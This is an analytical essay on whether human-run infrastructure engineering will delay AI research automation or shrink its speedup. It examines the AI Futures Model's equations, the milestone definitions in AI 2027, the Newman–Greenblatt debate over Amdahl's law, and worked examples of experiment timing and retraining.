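However, the model always moves people to the tasks where they add the most, as the Full Takeoff Model does. In this example, every coder ends up on the remaining tenth of tasks, which gets ten times as many people, and coding labor rises by a factor of 32.

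The model then penalizes parallel work by raising coding labor to the power of 0.5, because a hundred coders finish a project more slowly than one coder working a hundred times as fast. A 32-fold increase in coding labor therefore counts as a 5.7-fold increase.

Coding labor and experiment compute together produce experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets experiments done. If K is experiment compute, throughput is

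X = [a(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ of about −0.155

The exponent on K means that doubling the chips less than doubles the value of the experiments. This rho is much closer to zero than the one for coding tasks, so coding labor and compute can replace each other to a fair degree. Because it is still below zero, there is a ceiling on what coders can achieve with a fixed stock of chips. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI testing organization METR, reports that Lifland rejected a rho of zero because unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed amount of labor.

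The ceiling on how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research is very uncertain, with the builders' 90% range running from 2 to 201 times. If the ceiling were 20, for example, which is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, a 32-fold increase in coding labor would multiply experiment throughput by only 1.8 with the chips unchanged. Cutting experiment compute to a tenth would leave throughput at 38% of its old level. Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier guessed 40% by adjusting the results of small, informal polls. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence because the two forecasts share authors.

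Two further equations complete the loop:

research effort = research taste × X

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. S is the efficiency of AI software, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Multiplying S by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its research taste is.

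The model multiplies experiment throughput by research taste to get research effort, so halving throughput halves the pace of progress, however good the researchers' taste. But a company in the model can make up the whole loss by choosing experiments twice as valuable. Taste drives most of the model's later acceleration, because extra coding labor adds less and less once experiment compute is scarce. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one, and AI can eventually go well beyond that. An infrastructure bottleneck would therefore slow the model's software progress without necessarily stopping an intelligence explosion.

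This may overstate how much taste helps. Researchers acquire much of their judgement by seeing how experiments turn out, and the lessons of small experiments do not always apply to large ones. A company that could run few large experiments would therefore lose some of the experience it needed to choose the next ones well. The model omits this additional loss because it makes AI taste depend on effective compute, not on how many experiments the company has run.

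### Why no coding task stays human

In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at a finite level of effective compute, where AI can do every coding task. An ordinary logistic curve would approach 100% without reaching it, so people would always have some coding work left.

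AI Futures defends this choice by arguing that AI will eventually be able to do all coding tasks, so a curve that never reaches 100% would be unrealistic. That is a good argument for a ceiling above 100%, but not for 105% specifically. METR calls the default "somewhat arbitrary", and in its own simpler model, people keep doing a shrinking share of the work indefinitely.

The exact figure affects how long AI takes to automate the last tasks. At 105%, going from 95% of coding tasks to 100% takes about a third as many doublings of effective compute as going from 50% to 95%. If the curve levelled off at 101% and was otherwise equally steep, the last 5% would take two and a half times as many doublings as it does at 105%. So if infrastructure engineering makes up the hardest few per cent of coding work, the forecast date for automating it depends largely on this figure, which nobody has measured.

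The model has a setting for how AI's abilities spread across coding tasks. AI can learn nearly all of them at about the same level of capability, or a long tail of difficult tasks can remain after it has mastered most of the rest. Someone who expects cluster work to be slow to automate could represent it with a longer tail. But the tail includes every kind of hard coding task, and the model would still assign all the human coders to those tasks.

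The hardest tasks could still hold back coding labor for a while after automation reaches 100% and people stop doing them. When the company reaches the Automated Coder milestone, AI coders have only just become useful at these tasks, but they have had much longer to improve at the others. With a rho of −2, the tasks on which the least work gets done strongly limit the total.

### What the equations leave out

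The AI Futures Model measures experiment compute as a total. One experiment on 10,000 chips counts the same as 10,000 single-chip experiments with the same total compute, although the large experiment needs far more infrastructure work. The model also has no variable for how long an experiment runs, so its throughput is high when coding labor and compute are abundant, even if every important result is still a month away.

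Some of the model's authors had earlier built a simulation that followed experiments one by one, but the published model is simpler. It assumes that experiment compute will be the scarce resource, so Kokotajlo has named limits on serial speed as a topic for further study. Its builders have also said that they would have preferred to model how people delegate work to AI agents and review it, instead of using the standard formula from economics. That approach would account for a person having to approve each restart of an expensive run, which the current model omits.

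A shortage of infrastructure engineers could enter the equations as a loss of coding labor or as a loss of working experiment chips. In the example with a ceiling of 20, losing a tenth of coding labor lowers experiment throughput by about 2%, while having a tenth of the experiment chips stalled or idle lowers it by about 4%. The gap widens when AI has made coding labor abundant, since compute is then the scarcer input. Counting infrastructure engineers as coders can therefore understate their importance, because much of their value lies in keeping the chips working.

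The model also omits changes that could speed up progress. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move into research that needs less experiment compute. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, has suggested that superhuman researchers might also learn to run each experiment with less compute. Either change would reduce the number of large runs that a company had to look after. The estimates behind the throughput formula came from asking what people would do with more chips or more coders, so they may be a poor guide to what superhuman researchers would do.

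### How the forecasts have moved

With Lifland's median settings, one of the AI 2027 timelines models gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if AI found each step towards longer tasks easier than the last, and September 2028 if it did not. The AI Futures Model gave December 2031. In the comparison with the earlier date, the five-year difference had four main causes:

- Partly automated research had less effect before the milestone, because the new model took diminishing returns into account and assumed smaller speedups from the AI systems of that period (about two years).
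- Lifland changed several estimates of how quickly AI was learning to do longer tasks (about one year).
- The new model assumed slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff (about one year).
- Experiment compute became an input to software progress, where the old model had only labour (about one year).

The first item includes the correction of a programming error. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant AI's contribution to grow slowly at first, but their code set it too high for intermediate systems, which made the median about nine months too early.

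The year that experiment compute added indicates how much a missing input can matter, but not how much time infrastructure engineering would add. Experiment compute limits research at every stage, whereas infrastructure work would become an unusual constraint only after AI had sped up the rest of coding.

The December 2025 version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates earlier again, shifting Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

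After newly tested models continued a fast trend, the two forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He now thought an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, was enough. All of this evidence is about coding in general and doesn't separate out work on large clusters.

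The next update, later in 2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed the method. AI Futures now combines three estimates of when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up that company's software engineers). It gives uplift the most weight, and the three methods produced similar dates.

A simple version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's median estimates: AI makes coding twice as fast today, the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The full model has a higher uplift at the milestone, 32 in the median case, but the gain also grows faster as the milestone approaches.

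Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but a high uplift does not mean that AI does all the work. Under the model's formula for coding labor, a company could reach an uplift of 20 while people still did about 14% of the coding tasks, as long as AI did unlimited amounts of the other tasks and every human coder moved to that 14%. Such a company would not have an Automated Coder, because its research would stop if the people left. The simple extrapolation could therefore reach its target on schedule while people still did the infrastructure engineering.

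AI Futures also compares AI 2027 with events so far and finds that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. All the new forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowdown. Lifland still adds time for errors in the model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster who joined for this update, thinks the model is too confident and lowers its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

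The change most relevant to infrastructure applies after that milestone. In earlier versions, a software improvement could raise the abilities of the company's best AI without waiting for a new model to train. The latest version simulates the leading model's training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It therefore accounts for the time that one large job takes, but it still treats research experiments as taking no time and leaves out the work engineers do to diagnose and restart a training run.

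Halstead takes the earlier oversight as a warning that the model may leave out other serial bottlenecks, since real AI research has "many more steps and interacting stages". In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The six months are a rough allowance for unknown delays, which could include a slow handover of cluster work.

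## Do the milestone definitions already account for infrastructure work?

The milestone definitions cover most infrastructure engineering, but they are loose enough that an AI could meet them while still handling cluster failures poorly. Forecasters should expect later milestones if they read the definitions strictly, or smaller speedups if they read them loosely. In April 2025, the two sides of an argument about AI 2027 found they had been reading the definitions differently.

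### Newman's objection and the replies

The argument began with Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Newman, a software entrepreneur, added up *AI 2027*'s estimates of how long people would need to reach superintelligence without help from AI, and the total was well over a century. *AI 2027* fits this work into a few years by assuming that AI speeds up research 5-fold at the superhuman coder milestone and eventually 2,000-fold. Newman replied that such large speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly everything. Building a model also includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, and he expected them to delay the rest.

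In the comments below the post, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. That would rule out the later speedups of 250 and 2,000, but not the fivefold speedup from superhuman coders. Amdahl's law alone would cap the speedup at 5 only if people kept doing a fifth of the work at their old pace.

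Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that was no help with implementing experiments, which took up half of researchers' time, but was far better than people at choosing them. Research could still go more than twice as fast, because each experiment would be worth more. Newman accepted that good choices can make up for some slow steps. But he expected AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it became good at implementing them, in which case that skill would arrive too late to help the first superhuman coders much.

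Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a more basic answer. He read each milestone as a claim about the weakest skill that could hold research back. On this reading, a superhuman coder has to beat the company's research engineers at every pure engineering task. An AI that can't find the faulty server behind a stalled run isn't yet a superhuman coder. The bottleneck therefore delays the milestone but doesn't reduce the speedup forecast to follow it.

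Greenblatt added that AI would not have to be better than people at Newman's last ten activities. At the later milestones AI also works 30 times faster, so matching human quality would be enough to raise the ceiling from 100 to 3,000. He acknowledged that differences between activities could still affect the superhuman coder's own speedup, but doubted they would change the overall forecast much.

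Lifland said the milestone definitions were meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. He had not put much effort into defining that range, partly because he expected AI's skills to advance fairly evenly. Coding tasks that take a person months are often vague and produce few intermediate results that a computer can check. An AI that had learned to do them would probably be close to mastering other work that is hard to check.

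In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman conceded that he had read "superhuman AI researcher" too narrowly, as an AI that does what people with that job title do. Given the broader meaning, he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might expect the milestones themselves to take longer.

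Two disagreements remained. One was how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks and at tasks without easily checked answers. The other was whether research could go 25 or 250 times faster with roughly fixed supplies of chips, data and human experts. Greenblatt thought chips were the constraint worth arguing about, and that much better research taste and flawless implementation might make the same experiment compute over 100 times more useful. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong. He wanted someone to list everything that goes into building a new model. Lifland had worked on such a list while preparing the scenario and had not found it very useful.

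A commenter on the follow-up asked Newman to imagine an AI company with only 300 employees, all mediocre and 100 times slower than normal. It would presumably fall far behind OpenAI even with the same chips, so a company with the opposite qualities should pull far ahead. This is a good argument that research labour matters, but it doesn't address whether infrastructure work would be a bottleneck. The slow company's infrastructure engineers are slow too, so the argument assumes that the opposite company's infrastructure work has already sped up along with everything else.

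Greenblatt has since become less confident that AI's engineering skills will advance together. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take a person years or even decades. The results of these tasks are easy to check, and the work needs few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, he expected the limit to be more like hours or days. Because mistakes on a large cluster are so costly, the 90% limit is probably the better guide to when a company would let AI handle cluster failures.

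### What an AI could get away with

Greenblatt's reading is also stricter than the definitions. An AI 2027 author pointed out in the same discussion that an AI could reach a milestone even if it was a little worse than people at a few activities. Greenblatt agreed that requiring a superhuman coder to outperform people at every engineering task might be too strong.

Most infrastructure engineering does seem to count as coding for this purpose, since Kokotajlo and Lifland include running and monitoring experiments. A commenter called roottwo listed the components of building a model and thought that even a narrow definition would cover building and maintaining the software for distributed training. Greenblatt had explicitly excluded physical tasks, though, and another commenter pointed out that technicians have to replace broken parts, lay cables and check servers. An AI can often switch to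 a spare node, as the SmolLM3 team did, so a shortage of technicians would stop a run only when the spares ran out.

The superhuman coder's 30-fold speed is an average over coding tasks. No system could do every task 30 times faster, because if a fault takes an hour of machine time to reproduce, nobody can diagnose it in two minutes. But strong skills can hide weak ones in an average, and the definition does not specify how to calculate that average.

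Suppose that engineers spend a tenth of their time handling cluster failures, and that an AI does this no faster than they do but does everything else 40 times faster. Its average speed, weighted by engineers' time, is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1, or about 36 times theirs, so it qualifies for the milestone. But work that takes people 100 hours would take this AI 90/40 + 10, or about 12 hours, so it is only about 8 times faster overall.

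Lifland and Jurkovic describe the required speed as tasks taking "30x less time", which favours the second calculation. An AI could then qualify while being as slow as a person at some of the work, but only if that work made up less than a thirtieth of the total. If handling cluster failures made up 2%, the AI would have to do everything else about 74 times faster than a person to qualify.

The definitions also require breadth. The AI must be able to do tasks in any area where the company's researchers have expertise, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's version says it must on average do as well against "other top coders with complementary skills". An AI that could not handle cluster failures would probably not qualify, since some top engineers specialise in them, but one that handled them slowly or needed several attempts might.

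The Automated Coder's requirements are looser. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires the AIs to produce as much in total as the human coders would without AI, but doesn't require them to match people at each task.

The model's formula for coding labor shows how much weakness this permits. If cluster work is a share h of coding tasks, and AI does unlimited amounts of everything else, then it matches the human staff once it does √h times as much cluster work as they did. When cluster work is a tenth of coding tasks, the AI must do 32% as much of it as the staff did. An AI that could do no cluster work would have an output of zero under the formula, so it would fail however good its code was.

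In practice, a company would probably keep its engineers after reaching this milestone. If they all moved to cluster work, as the model assumes, they would do ten times as much of it as before, while the AI did about a third of the old amount. People would therefore still be doing 97% of the cluster work on the day the Automated Coder arrived. This is an extreme case, since real AI coders would not produce unlimited amounts of anything, and some of the engineers would be slow to learn the new job. But it means people could still be running the clusters after the forecast date for an Automated Coder.

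The written test is somewhat harder to pass than the formula suggests, because it compares the speed of the whole project, and poor cluster work would also slow the project by leaving chips idle.

In the simplified version of the test, a company reaches the milestone if it would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. The result also depends on job titles. If the people who look after training runs count as software engineers, the company would lose them too, so the AI has to be able to replace them. If they count as research engineers or operations staff, they stay, and the company could pass the test with an AI that had never repaired a run. Piskala found infrastructure work spread across several job titles, so two forecasters could easily disagree about whether the same company had reached the milestone.

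### A later milestone or a smaller speedup

Infrastructure work can therefore make a forecast wrong in two ways. A forecaster may define the milestone broadly but estimate its date from evidence about writing code, and so predict too early a date. Or the forecaster may correctly predict when AI will write code superbly, but assume the full speedup while people are still running the clusters.

The first error is easy to make because the available measurements leave out most infrastructure work. Newman pointed out that AI 2027's dates are based largely on RE-Bench and HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons, and that both consist mostly of tidy, self-contained problems. Coding uplift has a similar weakness, because human coders still handle whatever AI can't. A reader of the AI Futures Project's latest update objected for this reason to using uplift to predict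 when a company could fire its programmers.

It would be hard to tell from the forecasts alone whether their dates are too early because of infrastructure work. METR found that changing one setting in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each step towards longer tasks is easier for AI than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. An infrastructure delay of a year or two would be small compared with that 21-year difference.

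METR's simpler model never reaches full automation, because people always keep some of the work. If they still did the last 1%, research labour could rise at most 100-fold. In a model like this, infrastructure work that is hard to automate would reduce the speedup rather than delay full automation.

Either correction can be right, but applying both to the same work counts that work twice. In an invented example, AI becomes superb at writing code at the start of one year and equally good at running clusters at the start of the next. Research goes three times faster than it would without AI while people still run the clusters, and five times faster once AI can run them. The table gives each year's progress, measured in years of research without AI.

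| Forecast | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| No correction for infrastructure | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Later milestone and permanently smaller speedup | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Later milestone, with no help from AI before it | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A forecaster can describe the same events in two ways and get the right answer with either. The first puts the milestone at the start of the second year, with a speedup of 5 from then on and some help from AI before it. The second puts the milestone at the start of the first year, with a speedup of 3 that rises to 5 when AI learns to run clusters. The forecast in the third row is inconsistent. It delays the milestone until AI has mastered cluster work, then reduces the speedup because people are still doing that work. The error grows by two years of progress for every year the forecast continues.

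The last row shows a different mistake, which is to assume that a later milestone means research continues at its old pace until then. An AI that can write all the code but can't run a cluster is still very useful, and it could speed up research before the milestone is reached.

Some models automatically reduce the speedup before a milestone when the milestone moves further away. In the old AI 2027 timelines model, an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured by the logarithm of effective compute, provides half of the eventual speedup, also on a logarithmic scale. If the eventual speedup is fivefold, the halfway speedup is about 2.2-fold. If slow progress on infrastructure moved the milestone further away, an AI with the same coding ability would be a smaller fraction of the way there, so its speedup in the model would be smaller. Subtracting more for infrastructure would again count it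 twice.

It makes sense to both delay the milestone and reduce the later speedup only when the two corrections account for different work. A forecaster might delay the milestone until AI can diagnose faults remotely, and then reduce the later speedup slightly because technicians still have to replace the broken parts. A forecaster can also reduce the speedup for any weakness that the milestone's definition allows. If AI can qualify as an Automated Coder while doing only a third as much cluster work as the old staff, the delay covers the time AI takes to reach that level, and the remaining weakness can still reduce the speedup afterwards.

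The more consistent correction to AI 2027 is to move the milestone to a later date. Its fivefold speedup already depends on AI monitoring experiments, stopping failed runs and keeping the chips busy, so an AI that can't do these things isn't the AI Kokotajlo and Lifland described. A later date may not be enough for the AI Futures Model, because AI can pass the Automated Coder test before it is good at cluster work. The model's formula for coding labor already includes some of the resulting slowdown, but not the time chips sit idle while someone looks for the fault.

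## Can large experiments run faster while people still run the infrastructure?

Large experiments can run somewhat faster while people still run the clusters, but they speed up much less than small ones because computing takes up most of their time. AI coders shorten the work before and after a run. The run itself gets shorter only if it needs less computing or if the cluster does more computing per day, which depends largely on infrastructure engineering.

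### Timing a single experiment

Some of AI 2027's modellers drafted a simulation that follows experiments one at a time. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, the time an experiment takes is

time = experiment design + software design + programming + run time × monitoring efficiency + analysis

Each step starts at the number of weeks it took in 2023. As AI improves, design, programming and analysis speed up on a schedule that the modellers set by hand. Run time shrinks only through monitoring efficiency, a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls as monitoring improves. At 0.8, for example, every run would finish in 80% of the usual time.

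Writing code faster doesn't directly shorten a training run. The run is a long series of updates to a model, and each update needs the result of the one before. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person can shorten the run only indirectly, by finding a way for the chips to do less arithmetic or to do it more efficiently.

The formula has no separate term for launching or repairing a run. Launch work presumably counts as programming, and time lost to faults as run time. The draft therefore automates the launch along with the coding, as AI 2027 does. Infrastructure work has to be a separate step to show what happens if people keep doing it. The numbers in this table are invented.

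| Step | Large experiment (days) | Small experiment (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 1 |
| Coding | 5 | 2 |
| Set-up, launch and debugging | 3 | 0.5 |
| Run | 20, of which faults waste 2 | 0.5 |
| Analysis | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Total with no AI** | 32 | 4.5 |
| **Total if AI does all but infrastructure** | 23 | 1 |
| **Total if AI does infrastructure too** | 18.3 | 0.5 |

If AI makes design, coding and analysis instantaneous, the large experiment takes 23 days instead of 32, so it is 1.4 times faster, while the small one is 4.5 times faster. If AI also takes over the infrastructure and prevents all losses from faults, the large experiment still needs 18 days of computing, plus perhaps 0.3 days for the machines to load the data and start, so it is 1.75 times faster than at the beginning. The small experiment starts within minutes and is about 9 times faster.

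Run time is therefore the main limit on the largest experiments, whether people or AI run the cluster. If AI already does all the other work, automating the infrastructure as well makes the large experiment only about a quarter faster, but the small one twice as fast.

The small example probably overstates the problem for single-node experiments, since ordinary scheduling software can often set those up. Human setup matters most for short runs that still need many chips. If the large experiment took the same three days to launch but only two fault-free days to run, automating the launch would cut the total from five days to 2.3.

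### Running several at once

A lab can start one experiment before another finishes. The simulation has ten research teams, and each can have up to three experiments running while it prepares or analyses another.

The large experiment needs 12 days of hands-on work, so a team that handles one at a time can start a new one every 12 days. If AI does everything except the launch, three days of hands-on work remain, and the team can start four times as many. But it would then have about seven runs going at once and need four times as many chips. Under the simulation's limit of three runs at once, it could start one every seven or eight days. According to the draft, that limit should probably rise over time.

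Running more experiments side by side helps if they are independent. If each one depends on the previous result, the 23 days per experiment matter more, and extra chips help only if they shorten each run.

The simulation may exaggerate how long research has to wait. Its teams weigh each experiment's expected gain against its hands-on time but ignore its run time. A real lab with very fast coders would start to prefer experiments that finish quickly.

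### Ways to shorten the run

There are five main ways to shorten a run, and they differ in how much infrastructure work they need.

| Method | Infrastructure work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | Much more | Communication between chips |
| Better utilisation | More | The chips' maximum speed |
| More efficient algorithms | Some, to make them work across many chips | Finding them |
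| Stopping early | Some, for live monitoring | How soon the result is clear |
| Smaller runs | Less | Whether the results hold at larger scale |

Adding chips is the most obvious way to speed up a large experiment, but the speed doesn't always rise in proportion. When Lablup moved from 16 to 60 nodes, it had 3.75 times as many chips but, before retuning, probably only about 2.9 times the speed. Getting a result sooner this way can therefore use more of the lab's experiment compute.

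*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that in a three-month training run on the hardware of the time, moving data within and between chips starts to lower utilisation noticeably above about 10^28 operations. That was a hundred times the size of the largest run at that point, and companies would reach it around the end of 2027 on the growth trend the paper used. Above about 10^31 operations, a three-month run becomes impossible however many chips a company buys.

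Training speed has an absolute limit because each layer of a model needs the output of the previous layer, and each batch of training text has to wait for the update from the previous batch. For example, a hypothetical run with a million updates that take at least one second each would last at least 11.6 days on any number of chips. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, and wider models with fewer layers would make each update quicker, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect both to be difficult. Better connections between chips might allow runs up to a hundred times larger.

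Most research experiments use far fewer than 10^28 operations, so labs usually have room to add chips. The limits tighten if a lab wants results in days instead of months, because it has to spread the same work over more chips. The calculation also assumes the best possible way of dividing the work, which engineers have to find and get running.

Adding chips also makes human infrastructure work more important. If each chip fails at a constant rate, doubling the chips and halving the run time leaves the number of faults about the same. If people still need as long to fix each fault, the total time lost also stays about the same, even though the run is shorter. The next table applies this to the large experiment, with AI doing the design, coding and analysis. It assumes that computing speed rises in proportion to the number of chips and that the launch takes no longer.

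| Chips | Days with human infrastructure work | Days with automated infrastructure work | Gain from automating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 23 | 18.3 | 1.3 times |
| Twice as many | 14 | 9.3 | 1.5 times |
| Four times as many | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2 times |

Large experiments can run much faster while people still run the infrastructure, if the lab has spare chips. But quadrupling an experiment's chips makes it only 2.4 times faster when people do the infrastructure work, compared with 3.8 times when AI does it. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to run fewer experiments at once to get either speedup.

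Better utilisation has no such drawback. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 at about 30% of its chips' theoretical maximum, and reaching 45% would have cut the computing time by a third. Raising utilisation is infrastructure engineering in the narrowest sense, so it would go slowly if people had to do it all, but AI coders could write and test much of the improved code while people kept control of the cluster.

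More efficient algorithms can speed up large experiments with less engineering work on the cluster. If a new method reaches the same result with half as many updates, the run takes half as long on the same chips, and nobody has to change how the work is divided among them. If the method uses a smaller model instead, each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, so communication takes up a larger share of the time and engineers may have to retune the run.

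Stopping the large run halfway would save ten days, about twice as much as handing all of its infrastructure work to AI. AI 2027 counts early stopping towards its "less waste" factor. An AI that can read the live results could recommend stopping without controlling the cluster, though it would still need to tell whether poor results came from a bad idea or a broken machine. If people launch the runs, however, early stopping gives them more work, because the chips are free sooner for the next experiment.

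In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called slow and expensive experiments the strongest objection to very fast software progress, but listed eight ways around this. Apart from early stopping, they mostly require thought instead of cluster work, so AI could do most of this while people still ran the clusters. They include catching subtle mistakes in advance, analysing results more thoroughly, and planning all the company's experiments together instead of team by team. They also include running smaller experiments, if their results carry over to larger models, and working on things like prompting that need almost no experiments.

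### Does training time stop progress from accelerating?

The months it takes to train each new AI model might also stop progress from accelerating, even if AI researchers keep finding better methods. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they would not, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training.

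The argument starts from an estimate that, once AI does all AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If every generation of AI also needs a full training run, those runs have to become twice as fast too. One more doubling of efficiency is enough, because a company can then train an equally capable model with half the computing in half the time. The pace therefore doubles after about six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate extremely fast, because a company that needed only one doubling without retraining would need two with it.

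Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gave much longer delays. It assumes that AI has just taken over all AI research and that software efficiency initially doubles about once a month. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. Real progress would reach some limit sooner, so comparing the columns is more useful than looking at the dates.

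| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three times longer here because training runs are still long when research suddenly speeds up. The 20% estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their runs all along. Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether automation arrives gradually. If training runs start at 100 days, Forethought thinks the whole process is unlikely to take less than ten months, unless improvements that don't require retraining turn out to be large.

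In the 2023 talk, Davidson gave an example of how a company might trade some capability for speed. If it had found improvements that increased efficiency 10,000-fold, it could train for one month instead of three and still get a 3,333-fold gain. It could also delay retraining by relying on better prompting, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and software that runs the model more efficiently. Fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

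The assumption most vulnerable to infrastructure delays is that training runs can keep getting shorter. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if companies can't divide the work among enough chips. Its calculation leaves out the time people take to launch and repair runs, and better training algorithms don't help people find a broken server faster. If a launch takes people ten days, it adds a tenth to a 100-day run but doubles the length of a ten-day run. A company could retrain less often and put more improvements into each new model, so human infrastructure work would slow the acceleration without necessarily stopping it.

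### What researchers expected

Researchers at leading AI companies have also named run time as the main constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) summarises the five interviews from March 2024 that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for AI 2027, and lists each researcher's estimates. The researchers gave estimates for an imagined company with 30 fast AI copies of every employee and computing power growing at the usual rate. The table converts their answers into speedups, and its last column covers only the experimental part of a project.

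| Researcher | A past project of theirs | Overall AI progress | Experiments, if none had bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.05 |

The project estimates cover about the same range as the invented examples, from 1.75 times for the large experiment to 9 times for the small one. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people having different kinds of projects in mind. The interviews partly support this, since researchers expected small experiments to gain more than large ones. Coding takes up most of the time in a small experiment, and teams usually fix bugs at small scale before starting a large run.

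That last point applies to ordinary programming mistakes. SmolLM3's random-number bug and Lablup's storage bottleneck both got past the small tests, so infrastructure engineers still have faults to find in large runs.

The researchers disagreed most about the potential gains from better planning. One thought companies already used their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments, while another guessed that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a whole project by 10 to 100 times. The interviewers spoke to only five researchers, all from their own networks, and Forethought considers the group most representative of people who expect fast AI progress.

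None of the answers covers the case where people still do the infrastructure work, because the imagined company also has fast AI copies of its infrastructure engineers. The speedups would presumably be lower in that case. Forethought does mention that AI might not immediately take over the maintenance of physical infrastructure.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of speed alone, without the extra copies. Staff who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth as much computing per hour of their own working time. They guessed that this would reduce progress per working hour to about 22% of normal, so the company would still progress about seven times faster overall. But this estimate treats waiting longer for results as equivalent to having fewer chips. Even with plenty of chips, the large experiment's 18 days of computing would feel like a year and a half to these employees.

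### The slow company

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much progress a company would lose if its staff were slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing, measured in years of work by an H100, a common AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
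| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt, the main author, expects NormalCorp to need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. He argues that if going from slow to normal staff makes research at least ten times faster, going from normal to fast staff should help about as much. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp's research would be 20 times faster than NormalCorp's.

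The two steps may not be equally valuable. Extra workers help less as a company grows, so Greenblatt made the increase in staff much larger than the decrease. Companies may also have adjusted to their present mix of staff and chips, so that losing most of their staff would do serious harm but adding many more would hardly help. Greenblatt doubts that AI research has adjusted in this way, because the computing power available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, and they have kept finding uses for it.

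A reader of the post objected that SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because today's methods don't suit it. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish a normal training run in the one week it has. If AI research had always had so few people and so many chips, companies would have developed training runs that finish in a day and far more automated ways to search for good settings. SlowCorp would do much better with those methods, which weakens the case for a large gain at AutomatedCorp.

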